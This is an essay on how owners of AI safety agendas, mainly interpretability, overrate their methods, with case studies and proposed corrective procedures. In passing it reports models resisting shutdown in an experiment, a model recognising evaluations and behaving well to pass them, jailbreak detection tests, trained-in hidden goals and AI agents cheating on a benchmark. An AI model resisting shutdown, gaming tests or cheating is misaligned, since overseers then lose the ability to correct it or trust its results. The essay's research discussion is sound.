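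His broadest objection was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would far more likely have done so with ordinary prompting than with interpretability alone.

He also rejected the plan of listing every concept inside a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. A part of the network that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognizes guns. A model could also deceive people through a combination of parts that each look harmless.

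Finally, Segerie thought the field was far from its goal. One researcher had sorted interpretability into eight levels of difficulty, and only the top two offered any help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two. In one experiment, researchers refined their explanation of a two-layer network four times, and it still accounted for only 86% of the network's performance on a simple task.

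Segerie admitted that he had deliberately erred towards making his claims too strong. Interpretability tools have since improved a lot, so his estimate of the field's progress is now mostly of historical interest, but his comparison with simpler methods has stayed relevant for longer.

### The urgent case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He said that working out what models are thinking seemed "a task of overriding importance", and he presented interpretability as a realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable. He also acknowledged that what he had seen at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had inevitably coloured his view of the field's history.

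Amodei is clearly an owner, since his company has a large interpretability team. But he runs the company rather than the experiments, so he is about where MacKenzie would expect the most certainty.

### A tool and a fair test

Experiments on *sparse autoencoders* changed minds at Google DeepMind. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into many narrow features.

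A sparse autoencoder translates each list into a much longer one, in which every entry, or *latent*, ideally stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few latents that are active. Training minimizes

rebuilding error + *λ* × number of active latents,

where *λ* sets the penalty for using many latents at once. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so a low score on this formula doesn't show that the autoencoder has found them.

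Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team therefore tested autoencoders on a task that people would want done anyway. The task was to help detect harmful requests sent to Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. They chose a test that disguised the requests in unfamiliar ways, because they expected autoencoders to have an edge there.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones came with one of four *jailbreaks*, pieces of text meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

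The baseline was a *linear probe*, about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

Smith and colleagues expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. A classifier that used only a few meaningful latents should have avoided those patterns and worked better on new disguises.

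The opposite happened. Even in the final test, the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single latent could separate the training prompts properly. Classifiers using about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new disguises.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations. It lost only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts, but 0.048 on new ones, because the autoencoder had discarded information that the task needed. With that loss, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with at most about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

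The original autoencoders had not been trained on Gemma's side of conversations, so the team trained them further on real chats, which closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also reported that inspecting the autoencoders' latents had helped them find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have identified them by their question marks. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, and the linear probe benefited from the fix.

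Some therapy researchers, by contrast, seem to have tested their favoured method against a poor version of its rival. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an account of similar experiments by researchers working with Nanda, describes how easily this happens by accident. The team repeatedly believed promising results for autoencoders, but each time the advantage disappeared when they built a stronger baseline. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!", but they still accepted the results of the better comparison.

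Smith and colleagues said that their own result wasn't enough to make them change course, but that other groups had found much the same. One paper they cited, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), ran tests on many datasets and found that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent advantages. The two projects weren't independent, though, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

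The team didn't establish why autoencoders had failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done poorly. Or the autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly, which better training might fix. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising the tool anyway and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, though they still considered it useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and debugging datasets.

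This conclusion counted against their own work. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had listed scaling autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals, and it spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders.

### "Probably dead"

Nanda went further in May 2025. Writing in a personal capacity, he rejected two claims he used to believe, that interpretability is a path to highly reliable safeguards and that it is the only such path. Many people in AI safety reach these conclusions by reasoning that a deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations.

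He thought the argument held other methods to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. Researchers might find signs of deception inside a model, but proving that there are none is very hard. Even if they understood 99% of a model, the deception could be in the remaining 1%. He doubted that any method would give, say, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, unless AI systems themselves produced a breakthrough first.

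One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations captured more like 20% to 50% of the small pieces of a model they tried to explain. A third warned that many pieces that each made sense could still add up to something nobody expected.

Nanda's post also includes a correction. He had set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path to detecting deception, which he took to be Amodei's view. On rereading the essay, he found that Amodei hadn't explicitly made that claim, and he changed his framing. Nanda knew the agenda well and had once believed the stronger claim himself, yet he still attributed it to another owner who hadn't made it. Outsiders who know less probably make this mistake more often, and each time they do, the gap between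 owners' and outsiders' estimates looks wider than it is.

That July, Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for a podcast and summarized his position as a warning that the most ambitious vision of interpretability "is probably dead". Nanda described how easily people read too much into striking results. In one well-known experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the edit drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. The fact seemed to have been replaced because the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. But the model also answered Rome if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

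The interview sums up Nanda's shift as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That lowers the agenda's best case, but may not lower its expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he once gave interpretability a 5% chance of removing 60% of the risk from AI, and now gives it a 60% chance of removing 10%. The expected reduction has risen:

0.05 × 60% = 3%, and 0.60 × 10% = 6%.

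Someone can drop the claim that an agenda is sufficient and have better reasons than before to work on it. Nanda also lowered his rating of interpretability relative to other agendas. He thinks it is probably too popular compared with the rest of alignment research, and saying so discourages some of his own potential recruits.

One investigation by Nanda's team also came close to Segerie's prediction. Some models had resisted being shut down in an experiment, and Nanda worried that this might be a real warning sign. A colleague read a model's written reasoning and found it confused. The model had been told to finish some maths problems, and its reasoning treated a shutdown as an obstacle to following that instruction. When the team told the model that allowing a shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech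 interp techniques". Segerie's prediction was about catching deception, which this case turned out not to involve, but ordinary prompting did answer the question.

### A new favourite

On 30 November 2025, the Google DeepMind team published a new programme, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, mainly because its own and others' progress had been disappointing and because newer models behaved in ways that were much more worth studying, such as acting differently when they noticed they were being tested.

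The team admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its work on autoencoders. For months it had tried to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, without knowing how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. It now recommends *proxy tasks*, measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It also recommends that researchers try the simplest method first and set a time limit on open-ended exploration, for which the team itself aims for two weeks.

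Its main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers compared the model's activations on just two prompts to find a direction that corresponded to noticing a test. When they subtracted that direction and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the two-prompt comparison.

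This example counts against Segerie's broadest objection, because the researchers learned something from the model's internals that its ordinary answers didn't reveal. But he had also questioned whether subtracting such directions counts as interpretability at all. The DeepMind team agrees that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and says that the label doesn't matter. That is true for a researcher choosing a project, but the label matters to anyone judging whether the agenda has succeeded, because an agenda can't fail if it expands to include whatever works.

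The team had less to lose by switching than many other researchers would have. Google pays for its safety research whichever method succeeds, and the team says its members' skills and tools transfer well to the new problems. The new programme also suits the team, which looks for important problems that fit its existing strengths and recommends that other interpretability researchers do the same.

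It makes that recommendation *on the margin*, the second rung of the ladder of claims. It calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't say that ambitious work is useless or should stop. The team has lowered its ambitions, but it also says that the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising, so the owners are again judging their own method. Nanda promoted the approach in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

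### The defence of full understanding

Other people who work just as closely with neural networks disagreed. Leo Gao, who does interpretability research at OpenAI, wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the ambitious programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated". He argued that understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. As evidence of progress, he cited increasingly simple *circuits*, the sets of connections that carry out particular tasks, including those in his team's work on models with few connections. Gao stressed that he was speaking for himself.

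Nanda and Gao are both producers, so the certainty trough can't explain why they disagree. They disagree partly about how to measure progress. The DeepMind team wants people to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao judges it by how simple and faithful the explanations are. Each measure favours the work its supporter is doing, much as a reading programme does best on its developer's own test.

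A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the pragmatic measure because nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what people would do with mechanics or evolution, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The comparison is fair but selective, since it leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

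*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field can't pursue understanding and measurable results at once, because the measurable results crowd out the understanding. Its example is a newer kind of tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity produced the description, and the tool may report thoughts the model never had.

The DeepMind team has a partial answer, because a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Both sides could test their methods on this task. If Gao's methods found hidden goals that simple probes and prompts missed, pragmatists would have to take those methods seriously by their own standard.

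The 2026 results slightly favour the pragmatists. Goodfire used probes to reduce a model's false statements without a full account of how the model works. Sparse autoencoders had mixed results in the formatting experiments, which also fits the DeepMind team's view that they are useful for some jobs but not transformative. Neither project tried to explain a whole model, so the results don't show whether anyone could.

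### From theory to a campaign

MIRI, the theoretical alignment institute that Soares ran, gave up more than DeepMind's team did. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development.

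Poor results and faster AI progress prompted the change. MIRI gave up the kind of work it was best known for, so self-interest is unlikely to explain its doubts about its own research.

However, MIRI replaced a research programme it had considered vital with a halt it considers necessary, which is the third rung of the ladder, so it didn't become more modest about what is needed. It also acquired a new stake, because the case for a halt would be weaker if alignment research started going well. That stake can't have caused its original doubts, since those came years before the campaign, but it could affect how MIRI judges new alignment results.

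### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy differs from the other cases because the company lowered a commitment and may not have lowered an estimate. The policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and implied that Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Some advocates made large claims for such policies. In an October 2023 defence of them, *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a pause with clear conditions for starting and ending was a better goal than a general call to stop.

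In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Competition seems to have prompted this change, and no experiment had shown that pausing doesn't work. Anthropic may still believe that a pause would reduce risk if every leading company observed it. The change probably made some people who had supported the company because of the pledge trust it less. But it also freed Anthropic from what could have become its most expensive obligation. That makes it much weaker evidence of candour than a research team's report that its own tool performed worse than a simpler one.

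The rewrite counts against the 2023 claims. A company's promise to pause under certain conditions reduces risk only if the company keeps it when those conditions are met, and Anthropic gave up its promise in advance for the situation where keeping it would hurt most. But Hubinger also hoped governments would turn such policies into law, and one company's retreat doesn't show whether an enforceable version would hold.

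### Doubts that stay private

These cases don't show how often owners change their minds, because they include only owners who said so publicly. The best evidence on private doubts comes from the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which the psychologist Julia Rohrer and colleagues published in 2021. They collected 13 statements in which psychologists explained why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. They also surveyed 316 researchers from a range of disciplines.

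About 44% of the respondents said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Of those, only about 17% said that their doubts were a matter of public record. Multiplying the two figures gives

0.44 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07,

so about 7 researchers in 100 had publicly doubted their own work, and for each of them about five others had kept their doubts private. The respondents were volunteers, and people with doubts may have been more willing to answer, so the true rates could be lower.

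Losing confidence in one published result is also much less serious than losing confidence in a whole agenda, because a researcher can disown an experiment and keep their career, funding and theory. Doubts about an agenda may therefore be rarer, and researchers who have them may be even less willing to say so.

In the first section's terms, the owner's private belief *B* falls while the public claim *P* stays the same. The gap between owner and outsider then looks unchanged, but more of it comes from how the owner presents the approach, rather than what the owner believes, than before. If the survey's rates held among 20 owners of an AI safety agenda, about nine would have lost confidence in something they had published, and one or two would have said so publicly.

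## Procedures that correct for ownership

Most researchers who lose confidence in their own work seem to keep quiet about it, so a field can't rely on owners to disclose their doubts. Several procedures don't depend on this, but each addresses only some of the reasons owners rate their approach as more decisive than outsiders do, and the evidence is stronger for some procedures than for others.

### Rivals who design the test together

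In an *adversarial collaboration*, people on opposite sides of a dispute design a study together, usually with a neutral arbiter. This mainly counters attachment and motivated reasoning, because both sides have to say what each possible result would mean before they see the results. It also stops a developer from choosing a weak rival for comparison or a measure that favors their own approach.

The best-known protocol comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about why people make an error in a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought they were judging how well she matched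 a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He predicted that the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that the error would persist.

Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. Their average answers were:

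| Other items to judge | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and…" | "Bank tellers and are…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None (Hertwig's request) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five (Kahneman's request) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With the new wording, the error persisted in the first and third experiments but disappeared in the second. Nobody had expected the other items to matter. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions. They still disagreed about why and published separate interpretations.

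Under the protocol, each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter writes them down. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study won't settle the dispute, so each side may propose one more. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Mellers and colleagues thought the method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) four months later credited an earlier collaboration between two other rivals.

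*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary projects, especially at the start. They rarely abandoned their theories, though many developed more nuanced views. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had given up replied, so their account is probably too favourable.

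### Two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Its proponents predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appears and another when it disappears. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network influence one another. Its proponents expected to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, and predicted activity and synchrony there for as long as the image lasts.

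Proponents of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral laboratories then used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters. The proponents took no part in collecting or analysing the data. The analysts tuned their methods on a third of the sample and ran the final tests on the rest.

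Each theory failed an important test. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony that one theory predicted. The front of the brain responded when an image appeared but not when it disappeared, and it held little information about details such as which way a face was turned. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give an overall verdict.

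The proponents of integrated information theory read the results as support for their main claim. They suggested, perhaps correctly, that the synchrony was missing because the relevant visual areas had few electrodes, 12 compared with 472 at the front of the brain. In Gibbons, McBride and colleagues' *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), a plan for follow-up experiments on animals, workspace theory no longer makes a strong prediction about the moment an image disappears.

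Both camps could do this because the experiment tested where in the brain each theory operates, not its mathematical or computational core. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls the predictions "quite peripheral" for this reason. An interpretability team whose tools fail a test on today's models can similarly say that the tools will work on later ones.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times (2025) that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". That may be enough for a funder, because money and recruits can move when outsiders update on the result, even if the owners don't change their minds.

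Adversarial collaboration has also been tried in the debate about AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger over the next century exchanged arguments and evidence. Their views moved little, and Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presented the project as a study of the method's limits. The participants were arguing about events decades away, which no experiment could settle. The dispute between Nanda and Gao over how to do interpretability looks more suitable, because both could test their tools on the same models now.

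### One test for every method

A shared test compares methods on the same task and by the same measure, whoever owns them. It addresses the advantages that developers get from running their own trials, such as a favourable outcome measure or better delivery of the method.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a recent example from work done largely at Anthropic. Teams of AI agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to train ten common failures out of small language models. The failures included deception and *sycophancy*, which means caving in to a user's mistaken belief. For seven of the failures, 28 human researchers also supplied 30 ideas, with up to eight hours to develop each one. All 28 had published on at least one of the ten failures.

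Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on the third would score 0%, while one that achieved 30% on all three would score 30%. This makes it hard to win by excelling on one convenient benchmark. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents had to describe each method in writing before seeing its results.

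The best method devised by AI agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that picking the best of about 150 scored methods biases the winning score upwards.

Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 scores would average about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above their true score. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would average about 1.0. A fresh test of the winners removes this advantage. Chen and colleagues ran one for the machine-devised methods, which still beat the untrained models on benchmarks the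 agents had never seen.

Anthropic also owns the winning side. Its researchers built the agents, helped choose the benchmarks and implemented the human ideas, and the company sells the model that the agents ran on. The researchers have published the code and benchmarks, so an outside laboratory could repeat the contest and let people revise their ideas too. The laboratory would need to limit entries, because a person with a favourite method might be tempted to resubmit the same model to get a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in most cases an agent had done this.

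Shared tests work only where people can recognize success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that research on hard-to-check problems could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. On such problems, the top entry on a leaderboard might be the one with the most convincing mistakes.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

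*Abandonment criteria* are results that an owner agrees in writing, before testing, would lead them to drop a claim or end a line of work. They counter motivated reasoning and prevent owners from widening an agenda until nothing counts as failure. The owner picks a claim that a test could refute, then specifies what will be measured, what threshold counts as failure, when the result will be judged and by whom, and what will happen if the claim fails.

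Suppose an interpretability team says that its tools help people discover goals hidden inside a model. Auditors using only prompts and simple probes find about half of such goals, and the team expects its tools to raise that to three-quarters. It could write:

> By 31 December 2027, an outside group will train one hidden goal into each of 40 models. If our auditors find fewer than 25 of the goals, we will stop claiming that our tools are needed for this job and move half our staff to other work.

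If the tools are as good as the team expects, the team has about a 3% chance of failing the test through bad luck. If the tools add nothing, it has about an 8% chance of passing through good luck. With only ten models and a threshold of seven, those chances would be 22% and 17%, so a test that small would often give the wrong result. These figures treat the models as independent. The outside group should also rerun the simple methods on the same models, because those methods may have improved since the team wrote its criterion.

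The evidence for abandonment criteria is mostly indirect. In the consciousness experiment, agreed criteria made the failures plain to everyone, but neither side gave up its theory. Anthropic's promise to pause training was a criterion of this kind, and the company rewrote the promise before having to act on it. A criterion is more binding if someone else controls the consequence. For example, a funder could hold back the second half of a grant until the outside group reports.

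Timing is harder to get right. Chen and colleagues gave some of their agents a human idea to start from and told those agents to abandon it if another approach clearly won after the idea had had a "fair try". A fair try is easy to arrange for an idea that takes half an hour to test. But a new theory of how neural networks learn may need five years, and a criterion applied after one year could lead people to abandon it only because it was unfinished. Olds had the same fear about early independent trials of social programmes.

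### Correcting a stated chance of success

A funder can also correct an owner's forecast without judging the method, by comparing past applicants' claims with what happened. This helps correct selection and planning errors, and also exaggeration, as long as current applicants exaggerate about as much as past applicants did. The funder can use its own records to estimate the weight in the shrinkage formula given earlier.

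Suppose it has 100 finished grants, each with a milestone and a stated chance of reaching it. In the more confident half, owners claimed 70% on average and 35% of them succeeded. In the other half, owners claimed 40% and 23% succeeded. A 30-point difference in claims went with a 12-point difference in results, which gives a weight of 12 / 30 = 0.4. The average claim was 55% and the average success rate was 29%, so a new applicant who claims 75% gets

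29% + 0.4 × (75% − 55%) = 37%.

A hundred grants are too few to estimate that weight reliably. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the claims might carry no information. The funder would need more than 200 grants to rule that out with reasonable confidence, and few funders of AI safety are likely to have that many with comparable milestones. Several funders could pool their records if they asked applicants for a number and recorded it.

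The correction can also go too far, as it did for the observers who predicted when other students would finish a tutorial. It applies only to milestones that resemble past ones, and no funder has a record of past grants that succeeded or failed at making superintelligence safe.

### Paying for tests, moves and people

Organizations find it hard to drop the method that pays their staff, so some remedies have to come from whoever provides the money.

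One procedure is to budget separately for evaluation. On a £10 million programme, a funder might reserve £500,000 for tests run by someone other than the developer. The testers would be paid and would publish whatever they found, so the developer couldn't bury a disappointing report. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities in AI models, and the same reasoning applies to the methods meant to make models safe. Adversarial collaborations already tend to work this way. A neutral third party usually runs the experiment, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science*.

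Neutral testers may be scarce in AI safety. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) A tester who depends on the foundation that backed an agenda may hesitate to call that agenda a failure.

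A second remedy is a grant for researchers who change agendas, so that career capital does less to keep them where they are. The researcher in the earlier example needed two years to catch up after moving, and reviewers of an ordinary grant would count that against them. A switching grant would fund those two years and evaluate the work only from the third. The research on pivots suggests that moving does set researchers back, but not that a grant would reduce the setback. Such grants would probably attract people whose old work was going badly, which is partly the aim, because those people often know why it was.

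Funders can also support a person for several years without naming a method, so the researcher loses nothing by reporting that a favourite technique has failed. But the funder has to choose the person, and loyalty to a circle of friends could replace loyalty to an agenda. AI safety is a small field, and Transformer describes funders and researchers who share offices, friendships and sometimes homes. One researcher who had recently vetted applicants to his team said it was "just so much easier" with people he already knew.

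### Asking everyone about everything

A survey can measure ownership effects so that readers know how much to correct for, though it doesn't remove them. If every respondent rated every agenda and declared which one, if any, they work on, their answers would fill the cells of the rating model that the IAPS survey left almost empty.

The list would have to be much shorter, because asking two questions about each of 105 sub-areas takes 210 answers, while asking them about a dozen broad agendas would take 24. People should give their ratings before declaring an agenda, so that the declaration doesn't remind them which side they're on. Machine-learning professors who read safety papers but own no agenda could be the neutral raters.

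Repeating the survey could separate selection from what happens after people join. A good place to start would be training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors in AI safety. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and most applicants don't get in. Applicants could rate all the agendas when they apply and again a year later. If those who joined interpretability teams had already rated interpretability higher than other applicants did, that would point to selection. If their ratings rose more than those of similar applicants who were turned away, something about doing the work would have caused the difference. They might have become attached to the method, or they might have learned that it is better than it looks from outside.

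Owners could still game such a survey once they knew that funding depended on the results. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee when only five people work on an agenda. If the response rate were as low as the IAPS survey's, the most committed people could easily be overrepresented.

### Reviewers before and after the result

In most sciences, journals ask other specialists to check a paper's claims before publication. AI safety researchers often skip this step and post preprints or publish on forums such as LessWrong because even the fastest conferences take about three months, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research told Transformer. Journals can take far longer. The consciousness team presented its results in June 2023 and published them in *Nature* in April 2025.

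Conference review in machine learning has problems too. The work is unpaid, and *Transformer* reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. AI companies review their own researchers' papers before release, but a former OpenAI employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Reviewing papers for how they look probably widens the gap between what owners believe and what they say.

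Forums correct for ownership better than their informality suggests. Readers quickly found the weak points in the "only path" argument for provable safety, and others could read the objections without waiting two years. But forum readers choose what to criticize, and they come largely from the community that produced the work. Existing collaborators are the people least likely to correct for ownership, yet when David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, one reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

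Formal review doesn't guarantee a neutral judge. Hakwan Lau, one of the reviewers of the consciousness paper, had developed his own theory of consciousness. According to The New York Times, he gave a negative verdict, posted it online and helped write an open letter, signed by 124 people, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. His criticism that the experiment didn't test the theories' fundamental claims was reasonable, and others made it too. But a reader who saw only the verdict couldn't tell how much the rivalry had influenced it.

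AI safety might gain more from reviewing plans than finished papers. Reviewers checked the consciousness team's predictions before the final results were in, when the team could still fix a bad measure. A safety team could send its baseline, benchmark and threshold to two outsiders and wait two weeks, a small delay for an experiment that takes months.

### What the corrections could cost

Owners can fairly object that outsiders often don't know enough to judge their approach. An outsider doesn't need to understand a method to count how many past milestones were met, but designing a good test of sparse autoencoders takes people who have used them. So it makes sense to let owners and rivals design the test and have neutral people run it and count the results. Li's study of grant reviewers suggests that shutting specialists out altogether would make decisions slightly worse.

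Rivals know enough to judge an approach, but they have stakes of their own. Their specific criticisms are more useful than their overall ratings because other people can check a criticism. If an evaluations researcher says that an interpretability benchmark leaks its answers, anyone with the data can find out whether it does, but if the researcher just rates interpretability 3 out of 10, nobody can tell what the rating is based on.

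The hardest objection is that some ideas need 20 years of work from people who believe in them, and a field that discounts conviction may never start them. But a discounted project can still deserve money, which partly answers the objection. If an owner claims a 50% chance of success and the funder corrects it to 8%, a £10 million project whose success would be worth £500 million still has an expected benefit of £40 million. The owner also doesn't have to accept the 8%, and may work harder because they believe in the 50%.

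That arrangement requires one person who believes in the method and another who discounts the believer's estimate of how well it works. When a company decides whether its own safety method is good enough to release its model, the believer makes the decision, and nobody else has to approve the estimate.
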